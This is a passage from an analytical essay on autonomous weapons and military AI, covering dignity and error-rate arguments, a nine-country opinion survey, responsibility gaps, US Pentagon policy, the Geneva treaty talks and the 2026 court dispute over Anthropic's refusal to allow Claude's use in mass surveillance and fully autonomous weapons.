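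Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist, thinks opponents of autonomous weapons should not rely on arguments from dignity alone. People use the word in several senses, and soldiers with ordinary weapons also violate dignity in many of those senses. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubts that autonomous weapons threaten a victim's dignity more than other weapons do, since a person being bombed cannot plead with a human pilot either.

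Heyns and Asaro could reply that dignity requires someone to consider the man's life, even if he can't speak to that person. But their argument would then apply to much more than autonomous weapons. An officer who confirms a name for a strike after twenty seconds has hardly considered the man, so that strike would violate his dignity too, even though a person formally made the decision.

### A machine that makes half as many mistakes

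Suppose soldiers at a group of checkpoints would wrongly kill forty people in a year, and machines in their place would wrongly kill twenty while stopping the same cars and catching the same number of attackers. Leaving aside who would be responsible for the machines' mistakes, anyone who wants to keep the soldiers has to explain why keeping them is worth twenty lives.

The argument from moral judgement doesn't provide such an explanation if the count of mistakes already includes attacks that caused excessive harm. If the count leaves those attacks out, the machines may be worse than it suggests. The argument from right reasons counts against the machines, but Purves and colleagues accept that significantly better conduct can outweigh it, and saving twenty people seems enough to do so.

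Dignity could still be a reason to use the soldiers if it is a right that no number of lives can outweigh. But the twenty people whom only the soldiers would have killed have dignity too, and a frightened private who fires at a family's car has barely considered the people inside. If they did not know who would be shot, most people in the town would presumably prefer the lower risk, though lawful targets might prefer soldiers, who sometimes show mercy.

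The dignity objection applies to artillery almost as strongly as to autonomous weapons. Gunners fire at coordinates, and nobody considers individually the men the shell will kill. An officer did decide that the trench was worth attacking that day, but an officer who sends an autonomous weapon into the same trench for an hour has made the same decision. The other two arguments apply less to artillery, because a person judges the expected harm and has reasons for firing, and the shell does not then select targets.

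An anti-personnel mine resembles an autonomous weapon in that it may kill someone months after the person who laid it has left. Most states have banned such mines by treaty, mainly because mines cannot tell a soldier from a child and go on killing after the war ends. Both objections concern harm to civilians, so the ban gives little support to the claim that even a highly accurate machine must not decide to kill.

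Armies could also let a machine block a shot but not fire one. Suppose a soldier would wrongly shoot at four in every 1,000 harmless cars, and a machine would wrongly approve shooting at two in every 1,000. If the soldier could shoot only with the machine's approval, and their errors were independent, the soldier would shoot at only eight harmless cars in a million. Poor light or a misleading report could cause both to make the same mistake, but the rate could not exceed two in 1,000 unless the machine's own error rate rose. Requiring approval would also mean missing more attackers, and soldiers might die as a result. If the soldier and the machine each recognised 90 per cent of attackers independently, only 81 per cent would be recognised by both.

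If a machine blocked a planned strike on a building, the only loss might be the time needed to check again. Letting the machine block strikes would provide much of the protection Arkin hopes for. It would also avoid the three objections, as long as the soldier really made the decision to fire and did not treat a strike the machine did not block as one the machine had ordered.

### What people in nine countries find acceptable

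The arguments from right reasons and dignity rely partly on a feeling that there is something wrong with a machine deciding to kill. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides evidence of how widely people share this feeling. For the paper, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 adults online in each of nine countries between 28 January and 2 March 2026, using quotas for age, sex and region.

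Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". Three were non-lethal: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt communications. The lethal uses were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Respondents also said how far they agreed, again from 1 to 7, that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. The average answers included these:

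| | Finding supply routes | Identifying air-strike targets | Destroying units automatically | "Never without human control" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
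| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The automatic system received the lowest rating of the six in every country. But only the British average was on the disapproving side of the scale's midpoint of 4. People in all nine countries were fairly comfortable with software that identifies targets for a person to attack.

It seems inconsistent to agree strongly that machines must never decide about life and death but give the automatic system a middling or favourable rating. Some respondents may have imagined it shooting at tanks or missiles, since the question described a defence system without mentioning people. Others may have tended to choose high numbers. That tendency could also help explain why people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more favourable to military AI, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues had predicted. The researchers suggest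 that these people may want their own country to have a dangerous technology that its rivals are developing.

Belief that AI benefits society was the best predictor of support. After adjustment for other attitudes, each extra point on that scale was associated with 0.45 points more support for the six uses together, compared with 0.17 for each point of willingness to use military force. Principled opposition to autonomous weapons was almost unrelated to support for the six uses together. It was associated with lower support for the automatic system, but this association was about a quarter as strong as the one with belief in AI's benefits.

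The averages may overstate support. About 1,100 people rated none of the six uses, mostly because they chose "cannot assess", and people with principled objections were more likely to rate none. In France, 28.5 per cent of respondents chose "cannot assess" for every use, compared with 6.6 per cent in China. The survey was nearly over when the missiles hit the school in Minab, so it cannot show how the strike affected opinion.

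Surveys like this can show what voters are likely to tolerate. They may also have some legal relevance, because treaties on the law of war have appealed to the "dictates of the public conscience" since 1899, and campaigners against autonomous weapons rely on that phrase. These results give the campaigners some support on fully automatic killing but very little on decision-support systems.

Public opinion cannot show that a practice is right, since majorities have accepted many wrongs in war. This survey cannot show whether people would accept a machine that made half as many mistakes as a soldier, because none of its questions mentioned error rates or civilian deaths. It also did not include Ukraine or other active war zones, so most respondents were approving risks that would fall on other people.

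## Responsibility for a machine's mistakes, and trust in the people behind it

When Ramos's platoon shot the wrong people, he told his commander at once that the decision had been his. If an autonomous weapon had picked the same target, it would be less clear who could truthfully have said that. Philosophers speak of a "responsibility gap" when a machine causes harm for which, they argue, no person can fairly be held responsible.

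### Sparrow's argument

The best-known argument that autonomous weapons create such gaps comes from Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an unmanned aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A soldier who did this would face trial for a war crime. The argument goes roughly like this:

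1. An army can fight a just war only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths that occur in it.
2. It would be unfair to hold the programmers responsible for what an autonomous weapon chooses to do.
3. It would be unfair to hold the commanding officer responsible.
4. Nobody can hold the machine itself responsible.
5. So deaths caused by autonomous weapons fail the condition in the first step, and it is wrong to use such weapons.

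The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon would sometimes attack the wrong people. They also designed it to make choices they could not foresee, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander ordered the weapon into battle, but the more it chooses for itself, the less his orders determine whom it kills. Sparrow thinks the machine cannot be held responsible either, because that would involve being able to punish it, and a machine cannot suffer.

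Sparrow's argument applies only to a weapon independent enough that the people who made and launched it are not to blame, but too unlike a person to take the blame itself. Most present systems are not that independent. The program that gave Christo seven out of ten followed a formula that its makers could have tested on men with brothers in the army. If they never tried, they can be blamed for that, and so can whoever set the threshold at seven. The argument is stronger against a weapon that learns and plans, because people could test it thoroughly and still be surprised by what it does.

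The first premise is also open to doubt. Suppose a fin snaps off a bomb because of a flaw that no inspection could have found, and the bomb kills a farmer. Nobody is to blame for the death, but few people would conclude that the army was wrong to use bombs. Sparrow could reply that someone is still responsible for choosing a weapon that sometimes fails. But then an officer who sends out an autonomous weapon is responsible in the same way, which would help to fill the responsibility gap he describes.

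The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses the argument as the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. The name is useful because it singles out punishment, which is only one of the things people want after a wrongful death. An army could delete the program that bombed the prisoners, and some people might find that satisfying. But deleting it would not deter another program, and the prisoners' families would still not know why the army launched it.

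### Command responsibility

International criminal law already holds commanders responsible for some acts they did not order, under a doctrine called command responsibility. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes a military commander liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

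Command responsibility fits autonomous weapons awkwardly because it requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and a machine cannot commit one. But a commander is also responsible for his own decision to attack. If he fires an anti-radiation missile into a town where he knows there are civilian transmitters, his responsibility doesn't depend on showing that the missile committed a crime. Responsibility is harder to assign when he had good reason to expect the weapon to operate lawfully.

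Just Security gives an example in which the commander's decision covers only part of what happens. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and the drones search for them one by one. If the drones then attack in a way that breaks the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack is responsible.

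The commander's responsibility should depend largely on what he told the drones to do if the tanks moved. Tanks commonly scatter under attack, so a commander who set no limits on where or how long the swarm could search has probably been careless. If he confined it to an empty valley for ten minutes and a software fault sent it into a village, the blame should shift towards the people who tested the software, unless he had been warned of the fault.

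Even without machines, many wrongful deaths in war lead to no conviction. A soldier who makes an honest and reasonable mistake has usually committed no crime. Ramos could take responsibility for his order by admitting it, explaining it and accepting what followed, even if no one showed that he deserved punishment. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon can do the same if she understands the weapon well enough to explain her decision.

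### Accepting responsibility beforehand

Someone could also agree to take responsibility before the weapon is used. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens accept Sparrow's view that someone must be responsible for every action in a war. They think he overlooked what they call "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machines do.

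Suppose a general signs such an undertaking, and a weapon later kills six people in a market through a fault that nobody could have predicted. Sending her to prison seems like scapegoating, since her signature did not cause the fault. Removing her from command seems fairer, because she knew the terms and could have refused to sign. The undertaking might also do some good before anything goes wrong, because a general whose career depends on a weapon has a strong reason to read its test record and may insist on more trials.

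But the victims' families did not sign anything. They may reasonably want to know who ignored a warning or shortened a test, and a general who has agreed to take all the blame could make it easier for everyone else to avoid those questions.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that "the" responsibility gap is really four gaps. The examples here apply their division to a mistaken strike:

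| Gap | What is missing | Example after a mistaken strike |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame or punishment | Everyone followed reasonable procedures, but the strike killed a family |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain and give reasons for what happened | The officer cannot tell the relatives why the software chose their house |
| Public accountability | Officials who answer to a court, parliament or the public | The army will not publish its investigation |
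| Active responsibility | People who know it is their job to prevent the harm, and are able to | Each office thought another was checking the maps |

The general's undertaking might at least partly fill the first gap, but it would do little about the second. These gaps can also exist without new technology. The Pentagon's decision to withhold its report on the Minab strike leaves a gap in public accountability whether or not software contributed to the error. Better explanations from a program would not close that gap, because officials could still keep them secret.

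### Whether advice makes people feel less responsible

Active responsibility depends partly on whether people feel responsible while they are deciding. In an experiment that Adriana Salatino and colleagues published in 2025, military cadets played drone operators deciding whether to attack when enemies were present and an attack might harm others. They made some decisions alone and some with advice from either an aggressive AI, which tended to recommend attacking, or a conservative one, which tended to recommend holding back.

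The advice influenced what the cadets did in the morally difficult cases, and they said they felt less responsible when either AI advised them. The researchers also indirectly measured the cadets' sense of agency, the feeling of having caused something, by how they perceived the time between an action and its result. It was higher in the morally difficult cases, so the cadets apparently still cared about what they did, even though they reported feeling less responsible with an adviser.

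Those reports may have been partly accurate, since someone who takes advice has shared the decision. The experiment compared AI advice with no advice, so it cannot show whether a human adviser would have had the same effect. Orders from a person can weaken the sense of agency. Emilie Caspar and colleagues found in 2016 that participants told by an experimenter to harm another person showed less of it than participants who chose freely.

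A cadet's feelings do not determine how responsible she is, but they may affect how carefully she checks a target, particularly if several people share the work. An analyst may assume that the software compared a building with the no-strike list, the lawyer may assume that the analyst did, and the commander may assume that the lawyer would have objected. The check can then be missed even if nobody is callous. An army could reduce this risk by naming one person who must make the comparison and recording whether she did.

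### Trust in those who build, test, buy and command

A soldier who says she trusts her targeting software may mean that she trusts the people who built it, tested it, bought it and told her to use it. This view avoids much of the dispute over whether machines can betray anyone, because engineers and commanders can make the commitments that Hawley's account requires, even if their software can't.

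Trusting these people does not remove the need for evidence about the software, because honest engineers can build a bad classifier. The soldier will probably never meet most of them, so she has to trust them in their roles, as the wounded man trusts the medic, and somebody has to check their work.

Manufacturers profit when their systems pass, so independent testers should choose the test cases and be able to include the ones the designers most fear. Investigators also need records of use. Fogarty's inquiry into the Vincennes, for example, depended on the ship's data tapes. For targeting software, the record would need to include what the officer saw, which version of the program produced it, how long she took to decide, and what investigators later found at the site.

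None of this does much good if nobody can say no. A tester who finds a dangerous fault needs the power to stop the system from entering service, or at least to take the objection to someone senior who must answer it. An officer needs to be able to reject thirty-six of forty names without damaging her career. Penalties should fall most heavily on people who hide test results or order others to ignore them. If an army punishes honest mistakes as severely as cover-ups, its staff will have a reason to hide their mistakes.

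KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 audit by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog. The audit gives a partial view of how far the Pentagon meets these conditions. The auditors surveyed ten officials involved in ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the projects identify targets automatically.

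Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations. That may be reassuring, since every project of this kind has risks and it is better to know about them. Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six "responsible AI" tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the projects after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are across 300.

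The tenets come from a 2021 memo, and the audit's director told reporters that they are not a binding instruction. The office that helps to teach them was allowed in 2023 to hire ten people, but had filled only three posts by February 2026. The auditors said the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. A soldier who relies on that office to have looked at her software is trusting three people who have to cover the whole department.

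### Trustworthy to whom

Governments often describe their aim as "trustworthy AI". Wood complains that the European Union's AI Act uses the phrase without explaining what it means to trust an AI system. The EU's earlier ethics guidelines took a definition from a single work without developing it.

A more political objection is that calling software "trustworthy" obscures whom it is used against. The word usually reflects the point of view of the system's user or the public who pays for it. An army could have an entirely trustworthy program, one that is accurate, secure and follows instructions, and the program could still help it bomb people it should have left alone. The AI Act avoids the problem by excluding military systems.

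*Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) summarises an American presidential memorandum of June 2026 with four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Assurance means that systems should be reliable, robust, steerable, controllable and safe from unauthorised interference. Accountability means that agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and must protect civil liberties and privacy. These protections are worthwhile, but the summary of these two pillars does not mention civilians near a target in another country.

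One can fairly reply that the law of war already protects those civilians, and that an engineering standard need not repeat it. But an official who certifies a program as trustworthy after testing only its reliability has not asked whether the attacks it makes easier are justified, and readers of the certificate may assume that somebody has. It would be clearer to write that the program correctly identified 97 per cent of vehicles in a particular trial.

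### Soldiers as handlers

Wood proposes that soldiers act as "handlers" of opaque AI systems, partly to close the responsibility gap. A dog handler must consider what the dog might do before she takes off its muzzle, and she is responsible if it bites the wrong person. Wood wants the same to hold for AI. Officers could order a handler to carry out a task, but she would have to judge whether using the system there was lawful, and call off the attack if it wasn't.

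He thinks two other comparisons work less well. Some philosophers have compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, but using child soldiers is always wrong, and children under fire are less predictable than any acceptable weapon. Military writers also like the image of the centaur, half man and half horse, but it suggests a machine fused with its user, while the worrying systems are those that act apart from their users.

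Animals trained differently carry out the same command differently. A hunting retriever told to fetch will bolt towards the object, while a guide dog will first make sure its owner is safe. A system's handler likewise has to know how it was trained. Wood would have handlers take part from the training stage, see what data the system learns from, watch the mistakes it makes, and try to trick or break it themselves. After a mission, they would help technicians work out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining.

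This prepares people much better than giving an analyst a finished program and three minutes to decide. It also answers part of Sparrow's argument. If a handler knows from her own trials that glare off wet roofs causes the system to make mistakes, it is fair to blame her for launching it over a wet town.

Wood describes several limits to the comparison between dogs and AI systems. Dogs err out of fear or frenzy, while AI systems err because of programming faults, bad data or enemy interference, so handlers must learn different warning signs. A dog's mistake is also usually limited to one situation, whereas a mistake by networked software may point to a fault in every platform that runs it. Soldiers may also become too fond of their machines. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a damaged robot, even though the robot was meant to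 spare soldiers such risks.

As a remedy for the handler's fondness, he suggests letting her work with one AI program that can move between bodies, so that she could sacrifice a drone without losing her partner. This might work, but it would presumably make her more attached to the program and less willing to report that it needed replacing.

The proposal depends heavily on the "gut feelings" that handlers develop. Pilots and tank commanders seem to sense when something is wrong with a familiar machine, but they usually find out soon whether they were right. A targeting officer often never learns whom a strike killed, so years of practice might make her more confident without making her more accurate. Wood concedes, in a footnote about pets, that being familiar with something does not directly enable a person to predict its behaviour, and that some technical knowledge is needed too.

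The comparison with dogs fits decision-support systems worst. More than 100,000 people use Maven, and they cannot all have helped to train it. Maven also shapes what an analyst knows before she decides anything, whereas a handler lets a dog off the leash and watches what it does. And unlike a dog, Maven can change overnight through an update.

Naming a handler can also be unfair. If an army gives her no say over training, too little time and no real power to refuse, she becomes a convenient person to blame for decisions made far above her. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. To avoid it, an army would have to give handlers the authority Wood describes before holding them responsible.

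### The American rules

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), which replaced the original 2012 version. Its stated purposes include reducing the chance that failures lead to attacks nobody intended. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme, explains that senior officials must also review autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, unless an exemption applies.

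Nobody has formally defined "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances. A missile-defence crew on a warship and a patrol in a market need different rules. But a vague standard is hard to enforce afterwards, because an officer can nearly always say the level of judgement seemed appropriate at the time.

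The June memorandum required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the Pentagon's official list of directives, still showed the 2023 version in mid-August. By early December there was no public sign of a replacement, though the department may have written one without announcing it.

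Outsiders can also find it hard to learn when the Pentagon waives the directive. ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, summarises a provision that would make the defence secretary notify congressional committees of any waiver within 30 days. The secretary would have to give the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver would last. This would make the Pentagon somewhat more accountable to the public, although a classified annex could keep part of the notice secret.

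The Pentagon also approved a new version of the US targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The latest public edition is from 2018. The new version describes current systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions", and foresees others in which AI starts the action and a person monitors it. It also raises the possibility that the speed of war could require "completely autonomous systems".

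A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible with the doctrine's new chapter, because the official described present practice and the chapter concerns the future. The doctrine also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and says that unambiguous ethical guidelines are necessary, but it does not provide them.

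Plans for using autonomous weapons may be moving faster than the rules for their use. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the deadlines came exactly two months after the defence secretary proposed the command.

### The Geneva talks

A treaty could give other governments, not only the Pentagon, some say over what counts as enough human control. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Anews reported that by September 2026 a group of government experts had agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be binding.

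The review conference in November did not settle that either. The experts now have two years to draft an instrument and recommend its legal form. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. Several formal meetings that week were also cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

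The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). But the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. It pointed out that in October, 163 states had supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations.

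Nakamitsu is right that the mandate goes further than another round of discussion, because the experts must now produce a text. But the states with the most to lose from binding rules can still prevent them in 2028. States that want a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States and Russia never joined that ban, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would leave many of the most advanced systems uncovered. The treaty could still give its members a standard to hold one another to, and make it awkward for their allies to use autonomous weapons alongside them.

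Even a binding treaty would need a way to find out what happened in a particular attack. An inspector can identify a landmine by looking at it, but whether a drone chose its own target may depend on a software setting, and the drone's owner may hold the evidence.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over the AI company Anthropic's refusal to permit certain military uses of its models went to court. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, and its Claude models were the first of the most advanced commercial models on classified US government networks. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the dispute began when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful use". Anthropic refused because it would not allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

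On 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally found that having Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk" and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them for Pentagon work.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled for the company. The law in her case defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she held that the definition did not cover a supplier that openly enforced limits in its contract. She also found that the government had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

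On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The law it applied covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude in this sense by training it not to perform certain tasks. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The Washington and California courts interpreted different laws, and the Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions, so the two rulings conflict less than one would think from the headlines.

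The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the appeals ruling "completely validates the Department's position", while Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The judges in the majority wrote that they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the legal definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

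That is a test of reliance rather than trust, in Baier's or Hawley's sense of the words. A commander planning an operation needs to know whether the software will work on the day, and a well-meant refusal can disrupt the plan as badly as a fault. The majority thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing tasks the department considered authorised. There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position, because voters can remove a government that fights badly but have no say over a company's executives.

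However, a supplier's reasons matter to anyone deciding whether to trust it. If a company states its limits before signing and keeps to them even when it loses a $200 million contract, that is some evidence that it will keep other commitments. The Pentagon could also plan around a stated limit more easily than a hidden one, by using another model for the tasks Claude refuses. The Pentagon may have reasonably wanted to stop depending on Anthropic, but ending the contract would have achieved much of that. Barring contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work went further.

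Other suppliers will probably notice the consequences of the refusal. If they agree to "all lawful use", their contracts will set no limits beyond those already in law. No treaty specifically forbids autonomous weapons, so in the United States much would then depend on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite or waive itself.
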